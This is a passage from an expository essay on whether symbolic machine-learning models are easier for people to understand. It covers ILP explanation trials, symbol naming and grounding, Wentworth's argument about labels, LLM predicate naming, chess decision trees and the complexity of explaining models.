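The bound on learning rests on the assumption that people learn as MIPlain does, by searching through possible programs. MIPlain builds each rule from one of m templates and fills the template's slots with any of p predicates. A rule with at most j conditions has at most j + 1 slots, counting the one for its head. If n is the largest number of rules that everyone in a group can take in, the group's bound is

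B = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

The paper assumes four templates, two predicates and two conditions, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules and 32ⁿ possible programs of n rules. The researchers used participants' written answers to estimate n as two for the Mechanical Turk sample and four for the students, giving bounds of 1,024 and about a million programs. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules when written out in full, and there are about 34 billion programs of that length. This exceeds both bounds, so the theory predicts harm.

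This fits the results, but the researchers estimated n from the same experiment they used to test the prediction. It is also unclear why people would need to search through billions of programs when the explanation they were given already describes the right one. A simpler account would be that seven rules are too many to remember after a short lesson, and that half-remembered rules can be worse than none.

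The bound on using a program concerns the mental work of running it. Ai and colleagues estimate this by adding up the symbols that a person would have to keep in mind. A variable costs 1, a constant costs as many points as it has characters, and a predicate costs 1 plus the cost of its arguments. Their example is a single move in Noughts and Crosses, starting from the position b(x,x,o,e,x,e,o,e,o), where e marks an empty square:

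1. The position has nine squares and one predicate, b, so it costs 10.
2. The query move(position, S) asks for a legal next position S. It costs 1 + 10 + 1 = 12.
3. The answer replaces S with a new position, in which x has taken the middle of the bottom row. It costs 1 + 10 + 10 = 21.
4. The final value "true" costs 1.

The total is 12 + 21 + 1 = 34. According to the theory, an explanation can help only if running the learned program takes less work than solving the problem with as little background knowledge as possible. For a win in one move, the program saves no work, because either way the player looks for a winning move. For a win in two moves, counting pairs takes less work than going through the opponent's possible replies. This agrees with the trial, where explanations helped with two-move wins but not with one-move wins.

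However, the symbol count is a crude measure of mental effort. A person looking at a Noughts and Crosses board sees two marks in a row at a glance, rather than processing nine symbols one by one. The Island Game has the same logical structure, so the measure assigns the same effort to each calculation in both games, although winning sets are much harder to see on the islands. The measure therefore cannot explain any difference between the two games' results, and the researchers had to appeal to familiarity.

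### Teaching people to sort

The next study in the series, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether explanations of one skill help people learn another. It taught people to merge two ordered rows of fruit into one and to sort a jumbled row by weight, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. Merging is the main step in merge sort, an efficient algorithm that an ILP system had learned. Participants again received the system's rules for merging as text and pictures.

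In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, some participants learned merging first and others learned sorting first. About half of those in each order saw explanations of merging. The researchers recruited 124 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the 79 whose scores on a short reasoning test were within one standard deviation of the mean, which left four groups of 19 or 20. They scored each answer by its rank correlation with the correct order. For example, 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, in which only the 6 is out of place, would score 0.657.

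People who learned merging first were better at sorting afterwards (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either skill, and they did not increase the benefit of learning merging first. The researchers had expected the explanations not to improve merging, because the learned program took no less work to run than the simplest solution, but they had predicted an improvement in sorting.

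The researchers looked for subtler effects by matching the comparisons people made on the balance with those of known sorting algorithms. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, the share of attempts that resembled merge sort rose from 2.5% in training to 10% in the final test. Among those who had explanations, it rose only from zero to 2.5%, while the share that resembled quick sort, another efficient algorithm, rose from 17.5% to 23.8%. So people who saw explanations of merging were less likely to end up sorting that way. The abstract says explanations helped people adapt their strategies and perform better, which may still be true.

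These later trials also differ from the 2018 experiments in what people read. The Osnabrück students had studied Prolog and read logic programs, while the online participants read only translations of learned programs and did not need to know Prolog. Their results are evidence about the translations, and a translator who understands a program can make it clearer than the original. People without training might still get nothing from the programs themselves.

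### Explanations written by language models

Translating programs by hand requires an expert for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used large language models for most of this work. An ILP system learned programs for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Two language models that specialise in code described what the programs did, and a third combined the descriptions into an explanation for people without a technical background. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, then scored the results.

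People had to learn to choose the most informative test. A circuit has one faulty gate, and each test divides the gates into those that could still be faulty and those that must be working. If any of eight gates could be faulty, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, the most any single test can give. A test that separates one gate from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits. Ai and colleagues scored people's choices by how much information they gave, scaled so that the best available test in each problem scored 1.

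The language models used as judges rated the generated explanations above the hand-made ones from the earlier game and sorting studies, but they sometimes missed mistakes. One explanation used a strategy that fails in many circuits, and its three judges still gave it 8, 6 and 9. The researchers therefore checked the best-rated explanations themselves before showing any to participants.

The researchers recruited 150 people through Prolific, another website for finding research participants, and excluded six who took unusually long. Among the remaining 144 people, 40 studied alone, 62 saw generated explanations, and 42 saw short explanations by human experts. After training on circuits, everyone took a test on circuits and on two problems with a similar structure: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

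| Test | p-value for any difference between the three groups |
|---|---|
| Electrical circuits | 0.32 |
| Water pipes | 0.85 |
| Ordered list | 0.41 |

Ai and colleagues had preregistered these analyses, and none found a significant effect of either the expert-written or the generated explanations. With groups this size, a trial would miss an effect of a third of a standard deviation more than half the time, so small benefits remain possible.

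The researchers then divided participants by how well they did on their first problem. Among the 56 who had started well, those with expert explanations scored more than a standard deviation higher on the circuit test than those who studied alone (p = 0.046 after correction). Those with generated explanations did no better than those who studied alone. Further divisions by reading time and difficulty gave similar results for the other problems. Since these groups were small and the researchers chose them after the main analysis found no effect, the benefit of expert explanations needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

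Ai and colleagues suspect that the generated explanations were too long. An expert's explanation of how to choose a test took three sentences and amounted to picking the test whose smaller group is as large as possible. The generated version introduced four named strategies, gave five steps for applying them and ended with a comparison to binary search.

Length may not be the only problem. To divide the gates into two groups, people following the expert's text look for gates whose outgoing cables all lead to the test point, while those following the generated text look for gates that get all their power from the test point. Both methods produce the same groups when the gates form a single line, but they can produce different groups where cables branch and rejoin. Some participants may therefore have done poorly because they followed the generated text correctly. The trial also used models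 from early 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models might write clearer and more accurate explanations. Their explanations would still need to be tested on people, even if a language model rated them highly.

### Rules, trees and tables

Researchers outside ILP have compared different symbolic formats. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave people problems to solve with models in each format. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions alongside the resulting decisions, than with the other formats, and most preferred them. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked people to rank models by how understandable they seemed, and decision trees ranked above rules.

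The way rules are arranged also affects how well people understand them. In a decision list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so a reader who wants to know when the fifth rule applies has to remember that the first four do not. In a decision set, each rule stands on its own. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable decision sets*, found that people answered questions about a model's decisions faster and more accurately with a decision set than with a decision list. When describing a class in their own words, people with a decision set were also three times as accurate, and their descriptions were much shorter.

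These formats are all symbolic, and a table, a tree and a list of rules can express exactly the same decisions, yet people's performance varied considerably between formats. If-then rules, the format closest to a logic program, ranked below tables in one study and below trees in another. The models in these studies are simpler than ILP programs because their conditions refer only to properties of a single case, not to relations between several, so the rankings may not carry over. But the results give reason to doubt that symbolic form guarantees any particular level of comprehension.

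### What a comparison with neural networks would require

The control groups in the ILP trials by Muggleton, Ai and their colleagues studied examples without an explanation, so the trials show what people gain from having one. No group studied the best available explanation of an equally accurate neural network, and the case for *learning* in logic depends on that comparison.

One could train a neural network to play the Island Game, use interpretability methods to find which features of a position it relies on, and teach those features to a third group of players. The explanatory effect could cover this group, but Michie's criterion could not, because it requires symbols. The later definition by Ai and colleagues puts no limit on the format of a machine's output, and they note in the Island Game paper that broader definitions could cover interpretations of neural networks.

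The measure would need to change, though, because it scores how well people do the task, whether or not they understand the machine. A good guide to Noughts and Crosses written by a person would probably have a positive explanatory effect in the Island Game, even if it described nothing that the network computes. To measure understanding of the model, the experimenters would have to ask people to predict what the model will do, including in cases where it is wrong.

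The same change would matter for logic programs. Suppose a learned program contained the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Someone who understood the program would predict a low risk for asthmatics. If the experimenters scored that prediction against how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatics without special treatment, they would mark it wrong even though the person had understood the program. This problem did not come up in the trials, because each was designed to teach a program that solved its task. For the same reason, none of them tested whether people can find a mistake in a learned program by reading it, which is what a doctor or an inspector would most need to do.

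## Whether the names of symbols tell us what they mean

Anyone checking a learned program for mistakes has to trust that its words mean what they seem to mean. A doctor who reads a rule about asthma takes "asthma" in the ordinary sense, and if the system uses the word for something else, she is checking a different rule from the one the system applies. The argument for symbolic learning assumes that this trust is justified, but AI researchers have warned since the 1970s that it may not be.

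### Wishful mnemonics

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". Melanie Mitchell quotes this passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and finds the same habit in benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the warning, in a discussion of phrases such as "thinking machine".

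McDermott also proposed a test in which programmers replace the important names in their system with gensyms, meaningless labels generated by the programming language LISP, and see whether they still admire the system. For example, a program might represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Replacing one name turns this into IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which is much less impressive.

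Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part Of You* (2007) describes HAPPINESS as a LISP token with a suggestive English name, and replaces every name in a statement about happiness to give G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell from this whether the statement was about happiness, apples or hamburgers. "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back," he writes. He wanted to know whether a system could regenerate knowledge after losing it. A program that merely stores the fact that seven plus six is thirteen could not, so a person would have to enter it again.

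Whether a reader can recover a replaced name depends on how much structure surrounds it. Suppose someone replaced every name in the three clauses for even numbers and their background facts, including the numbers. A patient reader would still find eleven objects in a chain and a predicate that holds of the first object and every second one after it. The reader could guess that the predicate means "even", because being even is just a matter of position in such a chain. A reader could not recover HAPPINESS in the same way from IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), because that is a single isolated statement and happiness has no comparable definition.

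### The symbol grounding problem

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes this difficulty for symbol systems in general. Explicit rules combine arbitrary tokens purely by their shape, and people can consistently interpret the whole system as being about something. A logic program is such a system. The procedure that derived even(4) only matched strings of characters, so it would have worked equally well with nonsense strings.

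The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself, and not just for the people who interpret it. Harnad compares it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. This would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though scholars do something similar when they decipher ancient scripts, relying on the language they already have and what they know about the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

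The usual reply is that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad objects that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. He proposes grounding basic symbols such as "horse" in learned detectors, which pick out the features that distinguish horses from things people might confuse with them. He considers neural networks natural candidates for learning these features. More complex symbols would get their meaning from combinations of basic ones.

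Harnad was writing about minds, but a learned program, like a book, can be readable even if its symbols mean nothing to the program itself. The reader only has to interpret each symbol in a way that matches how the system uses it. Without names, she has to decipher the symbols, like the scholar with an ancient script. Misleading names may be worse, because she will not realise that she has anything to decipher.

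### Wentworth's argument about labels

John Wentworth's post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) uses the problem of names to attack the idea that symbolic models are easier to interpret. His example is a small causal model of the kind found in Judea Pearl's work:

```
season    → sprinkler, rain
sprinkler → wet
rain      → wet
wet       → slippery
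```

The season affects how often it rains and how often people use sprinklers. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. To find the probability of any combination of these conditions, the model multiplies five numbers:

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

Here P(rain | season) means the probability of rain given the season. The model seems to need no explanation. This is the same model with random strings as names:

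```
xq4 → m0t, zr9
m0t → vv2
zr9 → vv2
vv2 → h8k
```

Every calculation gives the same result as before, but nobody could guess that the model concerns pavements. Wentworth points out that the same model could also describe his sleep. The season affects the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both of these affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much he gets done the next day.

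His argument has three premises:

1. A model's behaviour does not depend on its labels.
2. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world.
3. Without labels, working out what a node in a causal or logical model stands for is the same problem as working out what a neuron stands for.

He concludes that neural networks are no less interpretable than the alternatives. A label reading "tree" does not make it easier to check that a node reliably represents trees. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, since their lack of labels at least makes it obvious that people don't know what the parts represent.

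For logic programs, one can state the first premise exactly. Let B be the background facts, R the learned rules, and π a renaming that gives every predicate a new name, with no two alike. Then for any atom *a*,

B and R entail *a* if and only if π(B) and π(R) entail π(*a*).

A program that solves a learning problem therefore also solves the renamed version of it. The exceptions are built-in predicates. Prolog has a built-in definition of ">", so a program would stop working if someone replaced that symbol with a made-up name.

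The second premise is more doubtful. A person can follow how a model works without knowing what its parts stand for, which is why students could apply the disguised "exothermic" rules in Muggleton's chemistry experiment. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined researchers discovering that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on a large causal network. That would be enormous progress, even if none of the nodes had a label, and anyone who builds the causal network directly has made this progress from the start. The commenter found this argument only partly convincing, because both kinds of network are circuits when compared directly.

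### Renaming a grandparent program

The grandparent program is small enough to show how much a reader can recover without names. Here is the original:

```
grandparent(A,B) ← parent(A,C), parent(C,B)
parent(A,B)      ← mother(A,B)
parent(A,B)      ← father(A,B)
```

And here it is with every predicate renamed:

```
g1(A,B) ← g2(A,C), g2(C,B)
g2(A,B) ← g3(A,B)
g2(A,B) ← g4(A,B)
```

The structure is still informative. A reader can see that g1 holds when two steps of g2 lead from A to B, and that each step is either a g3 or a g4. She can work out exactly how a new g3 fact would affect g1. She can also see that the rules apply to any number of individuals and that g1 depends only on g3 and g4.

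But she can't tell which of g3 and g4 means "mother", because swapping them leaves the program unchanged except for the order of its rules. She can't even tell whether g1 means "is a grandparent of", as intended, or "is a grandchild of", because the rules also hold if g3 means "is a daughter of", g4 means "is a son of" and g2 means "is a child of".

The program might not be about families. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had the ILP system Popper learn which places on a map can be reached from which others. Popper invented a predicate that holds when a two-way or one-way road leads from one place to another. The predicate's two rules have the same form as the rules for g2.

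The background facts narrow the possibilities. Suppose the reader also has the records of a large family, with a code in place of each person's name. She notices that each code comes second in at most one g3 fact and at most one g4 fact, while some codes come first in five or six facts. Following the facts from one code to the next never leads back to the code she started from.

| Meaning of g3(A,B) | Meaning of g4(A,B) | Meaning of g1(A,B) | Fits the rules | Fits the facts |
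|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is B's mother | A is B's father | A is B's grandparent | yes | yes |
| A is B's father | A is B's mother | A is B's grandparent | yes | yes |
| A is B's daughter | A is B's son | A is B's grandchild | yes | no |
| a two-way road joins A to B | a one-way road leads from A to B | B is two stretches of road from A | yes | no |
| mare A is horse B's mother | stallion A is horse B's father | A is B's grandparent, among horses | yes | yes |

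The facts rule out the daughter and two-way road readings, because nobody can be the daughter of five people and a two-way road leads back to where it started. That leaves descent from two parents, but the facts don't show the species or which parent is the mother. To settle that, someone would have to connect at least one of the codes to an actual individual.

So Wentworth is right that we can't fully interpret the logic program from its structure alone. But his third premise overstates the similarity, because the reader of the program starts with g1 to g4 already separated. Someone studying a neural network trained on the same facts would first have to find out whether anything in it corresponded to g2.

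### Where reliable names come from

In practice, nobody removes the names that come with the background knowledge, and there is often good reason to trust them. Whoever recorded father(john,mary) was using "father" in the ordinary sense, and the learner cannot change that. So although the computer does not need the label, a rule that uses *father* is about fathers, provided the records are accurate.

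A neural network trained on the same records has equally well-named inputs. The logic program's advantage is that its rules refer to these inputs directly, while a network's hidden units usually blend them.

Even an accurate output can have a misleading name. Users of the pneumonia model would naturally call its output the risk of dying, but the records covered only patients who had received the hospitals' usual treatment. The lower figure for asthmatics was presumably correct for those patients. Users would be wrong to read it as the risk to an asthmatic who had not yet been treated.

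A second defence of symbolic models came from a researcher in probabilistic programming, which represents uncertain models as programs. The researcher replied to Wentworth that most systems in the field search a space of programs that people have designed to be meaningful, and gave the example of a system by Lake and colleagues that learns programs for drawing handwritten characters. If every program in the space builds characters out of pen strokes, a reader knows roughly what any part of a learned program does, whatever its name. Another participant accepted the example but doubted that the approach could extend to a model of the whole world, and asked how anyone would automatically put English labels on the intuitions the physicist Ed Witten uses to think about mathematics.

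One commenter thought Wentworth's title was too strong because interpretability also depends on the number of parts. If one model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a problem and a neural network needs 5,000, the first is easier to interpret, since a person could work out what each of the five does. If they needed a trillion and a quadrillion, neither would be interpretable. This advantage depends on how often symbolic models stay small, which has little to do with labels.

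Another commenter objected that Wentworth was comparing models that people build with models that machines learn. Someone drew the sprinkler network by hand and chose a meaning for every node. A neural network would be just as interpretable if a person had picked a meaning for each neuron and set the weights accordingly. ILP falls between these cases, because people usually supply the basic predicates and the machine learns the rules.

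### When the system invents its own predicates

An invented predicate comes with no records and no human-chosen name. But the learner has to define it, and the definition may lead back to predicates that people understand. If a program contains an unnamed predicate that holds of mothers and fathers, a reader can substitute "mother or father" wherever it occurs.

Substitution can make a definition much longer. The definition of "great-grandparent" grows from three rules to eight when a reader substitutes for "parent", and each further generation doubles the number. A learner could define a relation that spans eight generations in five rules by inventing predicates that span one, two and four. Without those predicates, the relation would need 2⁸ = 256 rules. Substitution never ends for a predicate that refers to itself, such as "ancestor". A reader can still apply such a definition but has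 to recognise the concept herself.

Invented predicates affect the other defences differently. If the designers required an invented predicate to have two arguments, as in differentiable ILP, a reader knows that it relates two things but not which relation it is. The point about small numbers still holds because it doesn't depend on where the names came from. If a neural network determines when an invented predicate applies, the reader has no definition to substitute, and the predicate's use may stop matching any name someone gives it.

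### Naming invented predicates with language models

ILP researchers have recently tried to solve the naming problem with large language models. Gentili and colleagues took logic programs with known names, replaced some of the names with placeholders, and had seven models suggest new ones. Each model suggested three names and picked one as the best. Four of the models then scored each name 1 if it was correct and precise, 0.5 if correct but too general, and 0 otherwise. Fourteen people scored most of the same names.

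The better models did well on simple programs. When the researchers hid "parent" in the grandparent rule, six of the seven models suggested it. This was much easier than the renaming test above, because "grandparent" was still there as a clue. GPT-5 also had a clue when it suggested "direct connection" for the predicate that Popper had invented, because the definition mentioned roads.

Other mistakes were more revealing:

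- For a predicate that meant "divisor", most suggestions amounted to "divisible", which reverses the relation. None of the model judges picked the right name, but the people did.
- For two predicates that simply multiplied and divided, inside a rule for the least common multiple, the model judges preferred names that referred to the least common multiple. Those names described where the predicates occurred rather than what they computed.
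- For one family predicate, 8 of the 14 people gave full or half marks to the wrong name "ancestor", although the correct name scored higher overall.

The method failed on a real set of chemical rules from which the researchers had removed nearly all the names. Some of the suggested names resembled the originals, but only a chemist could have judged whether they were right. Most of these trials were run in early 2025 with models such as GPT-4o. Current models would probably do better, but the names would still be hard to check.

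Requiring a name to match the original is also too strict, since several names may be equally good. *Neural Variable Name Repair* (2025), which trains a language model to rename variables in ordinary code, gives partial credit for names with similar meanings, such as "buf" for "buffer". However, a similarity score could also reward "divisible" in place of "divisor". A more direct test would show people only the name and ask them to predict when the predicate holds. Their answer for the pair (3, 12) would show whether they took the name to mean "is a divisor of", which is true of the pair, or "is divisible by", which is not.

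We would need to choose the test cases carefully. For example, Ann, her son Bob and his son Cal form six ordered pairs. "Parent" and "ancestor" agree on five of them and differ only on (Ann, Cal), so a randomly chosen case would usually not reveal the mistake.

In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a language model both invent and name the predicates. The model proposes a named definition, and Prolog runs it on positive and negative examples and returns the results so that the model can revise it. An ILP system then uses the predicates to learn rules for nine kinds of poker hand. Without invented predicates, the ILP system learned none of the nine when the cards had no fixed positions. With them, it found the correct rule in 58% of trials without Prolog's checks and 80% with them. The checks test only what a predicate does, and the researchers did not score the names.

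To stop the language models from using what they knew about poker, Yu and colleagues disguised each hand as a train, with cards as cars, suits as shapes and ranks as load numbers. When they asked a model what the data were about, it consistently answered that this was a well-known ILP puzzle about trains. When they used neutral names such as X₁ and X₂ instead, it immediately recognised poker. The false names had therefore hidden a subject that the model could identify from the data. This was only a quick check, and the model may have recognised a famous public dataset rather than worked out what the symbols meant. The system still learned correct rules from the disguised data, much as Wentworth's first premise would predict.

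But that premise does not fully apply to ADVENT, because the language model reads the names and definitions of earlier predicates when it decides which to reuse. A wrong name could therefore harm what the system learns next. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, changed the names in programs without changing what the programs did. Language models generally did worse as the names became less informative or more misleading, and their answers often followed the meaning that a false name suggested. Special prompts and further training did not remove the problem. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) treats confident misreading of badly named code as a human failing that language models may share.

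One of ADVENT's successes shows how such a misreading could happen. For hands with one pair, the system learned this rule, which Yu and colleagues translated back into poker terms:

```
one_pair(A) ← has_duplicate_rank(A)
```

The invented predicate holds if two different cards in the hand have the same rank, so its name is accurate. But a full house and four of a kind also contain two cards of the same rank, so the system learned "at least one pair". The rule works as a test for one pair only because the negative examples for each kind of hand came from lower-ranking hands, and no hand that ranks below one pair has two cards of the same rank. A reader who saw only the name *one_pair* would misunderstand the rule, but could find the mistake by reading the two definitions.

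## How size affects the readability of symbolic models

The misleading poker rule was easy to catch because a reader had only two short definitions to compare. In a program with two thousand definitions, she might never compare those two. The experiments with human readers also used short programs, so they are weak evidence about long ones. By the 1980s, chess players had met the same problem in decision trees that were entirely symbolic and correct.

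### Decision trees that chess experts could not understand

ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan, learns decision trees from examples. Each example consists of the answers to a fixed set of questions, called attributes, and the correct class. For a position in a chess endgame, an attribute might be whether the black king can capture the pawn at once, and the class might be "won" or "drawn". ID3 builds a tree that fits a small sample of the examples, adds some of the other examples that the tree gets wrong to the sample, and builds a new tree. It repeats this until no errors remain. If the examples cover every legal position, the finished tree is correct for the whole endgame.

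Michie reported that one such tree was correct and efficient, but that chess experts found no meaning at all in it, "just a total blackout". In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines takes the remark from Quinlan, who agreed with Michie that such a structure does not qualify as knowledge.

Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, asked whether ID3 could produce decision trees for chess endgames that were both correct and "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and apply them mentally to any position. He started with king and pawn against king. The harder test was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the pawn one step from becoming a queen. This endgame has 209,718 legal positions, and Shapiro found no chess book that covered it.

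His method, *structured induction*, begins with a person who knows the game and breaks the problem into smaller ones. ID3 learns a separate tree for each part, and the answer from one tree becomes an attribute in the tree above it. For the rook endgame this produced nine trees. The top one amounts to a rule that a chess player can read. White wins if White can safely capture the black rook. Otherwise White still wins, unless at least one of these is true:

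- a black piece controls the square where the pawn would become a queen;
- the white king is in stalemate;
- Black threatens a delayed skewer, in which the rook checks the king and takes the new queen once the king has moved away;
- Black has some simpler way to delay the new queen.

The last two conditions have their own trees, so someone who wants to know what counts as a simple delay can look at that tree and ignore the rest.

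Shapiro also ran ID3 on the same endgame without the subproblems, giving it all 36 basic attributes at once.

| | With subproblems | Without subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all positions | 100% | 100% |
| Training examples needed | 61 | about 175 |
| Nodes | 122 | 95.6 on average |
| Cost of classifying a position (kilobyte-seconds) | 0.135 | 0.114 |

The count of 122 nodes comes from Gaines and the other figures from Shapiro. If both counted the same way, the readable version was the larger one, so total size can't explain why it was easier to read. It gave people less to consider at a time. Most of its nine trees have a single main branch, on which each test either gives the tree's answer or leads to the next test. Shapiro concluded that people can work with a tree of this shape if it has no more than about seven tests.

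### What the readable version cost

The rook endgame took about ten person-weeks, not counting the time Shapiro spent building his software. After four weeks the trees were wrong on 1,918 positions, less than 1% of the total. Another six weeks, with examples from the American chess master Danny Kopec, brought this down to 15. Shapiro then corrected those in under two hours using a complete database of answers. The simpler endgame took about six person-weeks, half spent on special cases in two of its subproblems. He estimated that conventional programming could have taken several months.

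ID3 learned the trees, but people supplied much of the knowledge in the result, including the organisation that made the trees readable. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the subproblems, its trees were right on 72% of positions on average, compared with 62% for always answering "won". Using a measure from information theory, he estimated that the structure supplied by experts accounted for 84% of the solution's power to classify positions. The experts had also chosen the attributes, which he counted separately.

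The evidence that Shapiro's trees were readable is weak. He ranked them himself, from "poor" to "excellent", and did not test whether chess players could use them. He acknowledged that the trees for the simpler endgame had the right shape but were harder to understand, because he had kept altering the attributes to remove individual errors until they became "cumbersome and internally opaque". An attribute is a piece of program code with a short name, so a tree can look simple even when the code behind its attributes is hard to understand.

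He also found two positions in which White had been checkmated and the trees gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Tests meant for other situations had classified these positions before the trees reached the test for checkmate. A player who asked why White had not won would have received an accurate account of the computation, but it would have explained the chess poorly because it left out the checkmate.

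Gaines later challenged the idea that people have to supply the structure. He used a learner called Induct, which writes a default conclusion, then the exceptions to it, then exceptions to the exceptions. Induct started from the 3,196 combinations of attribute values that occur in the rook endgame, with no subproblems, and produced a diagram that Gaines considered about as simple as the expert version in the same format. He thought this was possible because the experts' knowledge lay mainly in the attributes, which Induct still had. Another system, Muggleton's Duce, needed 553 rules for the same endgame, which Gaines reckoned was at least ten times as much. A better format can therefore replace some of the structure an expert would supply, although Gaines, too, judged readability from his own diagrams.

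### A proof that nobody can read

Shapiro's unstructured trees had only about a hundred nodes, but symbolic reasoning can be too long for a person to read in full, however it is arranged. The best-known example is the solution to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether every natural number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

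They used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Their formula has a variable for each number, which is true if the number is red. For each triple, one clause requires at least one red number and another requires at least one blue number.

*The Science of Brute Force* illustrates the method with a small relative of the problem: colour the numbers 1 to 9 so that no three different numbers with a + b = c share a colour. Suppose that 1 and 3 are both blue. Then:

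1. 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3.
2. 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4.
3. 6 must be blue, because 2 + 4 = 6.
4. 7 must be red, because 1 + 6 = 7.
5. 9 must be red, because 3 + 6 = 9.
6. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are now red, so this case is impossible.

Six cases like this one cover all 512 possible colourings. Anyone with a pencil can check the whole proof in a few minutes.

The proof for Pythagorean triples consists of equally simple steps, but it has a million cases and takes up almost 200 terabytes. Each case averages nearly 200 megabytes, about as much text as two hundred long novels. Finding the proof took about two days on 800 processor cores. *The Science of Brute Force* calls proofs of this kind "beyond human understanding" and says that only computational proofs of the result are known.

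People can still have good reason to believe it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a formally verified checking program. Its developers rebuilt the proof, expanding it from 175 to 389 terabytes, because a more detailed proof is easier for a machine to check. The checker then took 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that the million cases cover every possibility and that each one is impossible. A person still has to check that the original formula correctly expresses the problem, which is manageable because the rule that generates the clauses fits in a sentence.

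This proof is hard to reconcile with the view that symbolic form makes knowledge readable. It is explicit, its symbols have exact meanings and every step is valid, but nobody understands it as a whole. It is less of a problem for the view that symbols help people *trust* a result, because a machine could check the whole proof. Writing a learned medical model in logic would not by itself allow the same kind of check, because doctors have no equally precise question to check the model against.

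### What a comparison should hold equal

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton denies that rule-based systems and decision trees are inherently interpretable, because a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A yes-or-no majority vote among eleven people shows how large the difference can be. A single artificial neuron can compute the result by adding up the yes votes and checking whether the total exceeds 5.5. A decision tree has to check one vote at a time until one side has six, with a separate branch for every possible sequence of votes, so it needs at least 924 leaves.

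A person could simulate the neuron in seconds but could not grasp the whole tree, although the path for any one vote has at most eleven questions. Lipton therefore suggests distinguishing the size of a model from the amount of computation that a single prediction requires. The example is also unrepresentative of symbolic models in general. The tree is large because decision trees cannot count, and a symbolic language that allowed counting could express the rule as "at least six of the eleven voted yes".

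A fair comparison would match the models' inputs as well as their accuracy. Comparing Shapiro's trees with a neural network trained on raw board positions would credit the trees with work that chess experts did when they chose the attributes. The comparison should also allow equal human effort to make each model readable. Ten weeks of organising helps a set of trees a lot, and a small network might also look more readable after ten weeks of study.

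### How hard it is to explain one decision

The comparison also depends on what someone wants to know. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, defined several questions about a model's decisions and worked out how fast the effort of answering them grows with the size of the model. One of their questions concerns *sufficient reasons*. Let M be a model with yes-or-no inputs, x a particular case and k a number. The question is:

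Is there a set S of at most k inputs such that M(y) = M(x) for every case y that agrees with x on all the inputs in S?

Suppose eight people in the vote said yes. Any six of those yes votes are a sufficient reason for the result, because the other five votes could not change it. No five votes are enough, so the answer is yes for k = 6 and no for k = 5.

Barceló and colleagues compared linear models, multilayer neural networks and free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches may merge. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No fast method is known for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The other two hard classes in the table are probably even harder.

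| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs change the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

All three questions are hard to answer for multilayer networks, which supports the common belief that these networks are difficult to interpret. Neither decision trees nor linear models are easier overall. In a decision tree, it is easy to find the smallest change that would alter a decision by checking every leaf with a different answer, counting the inputs that would have to change to reach it, and taking the lowest count. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a tree, while in a linear model one can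 find it by picking the inputs that contribute most.

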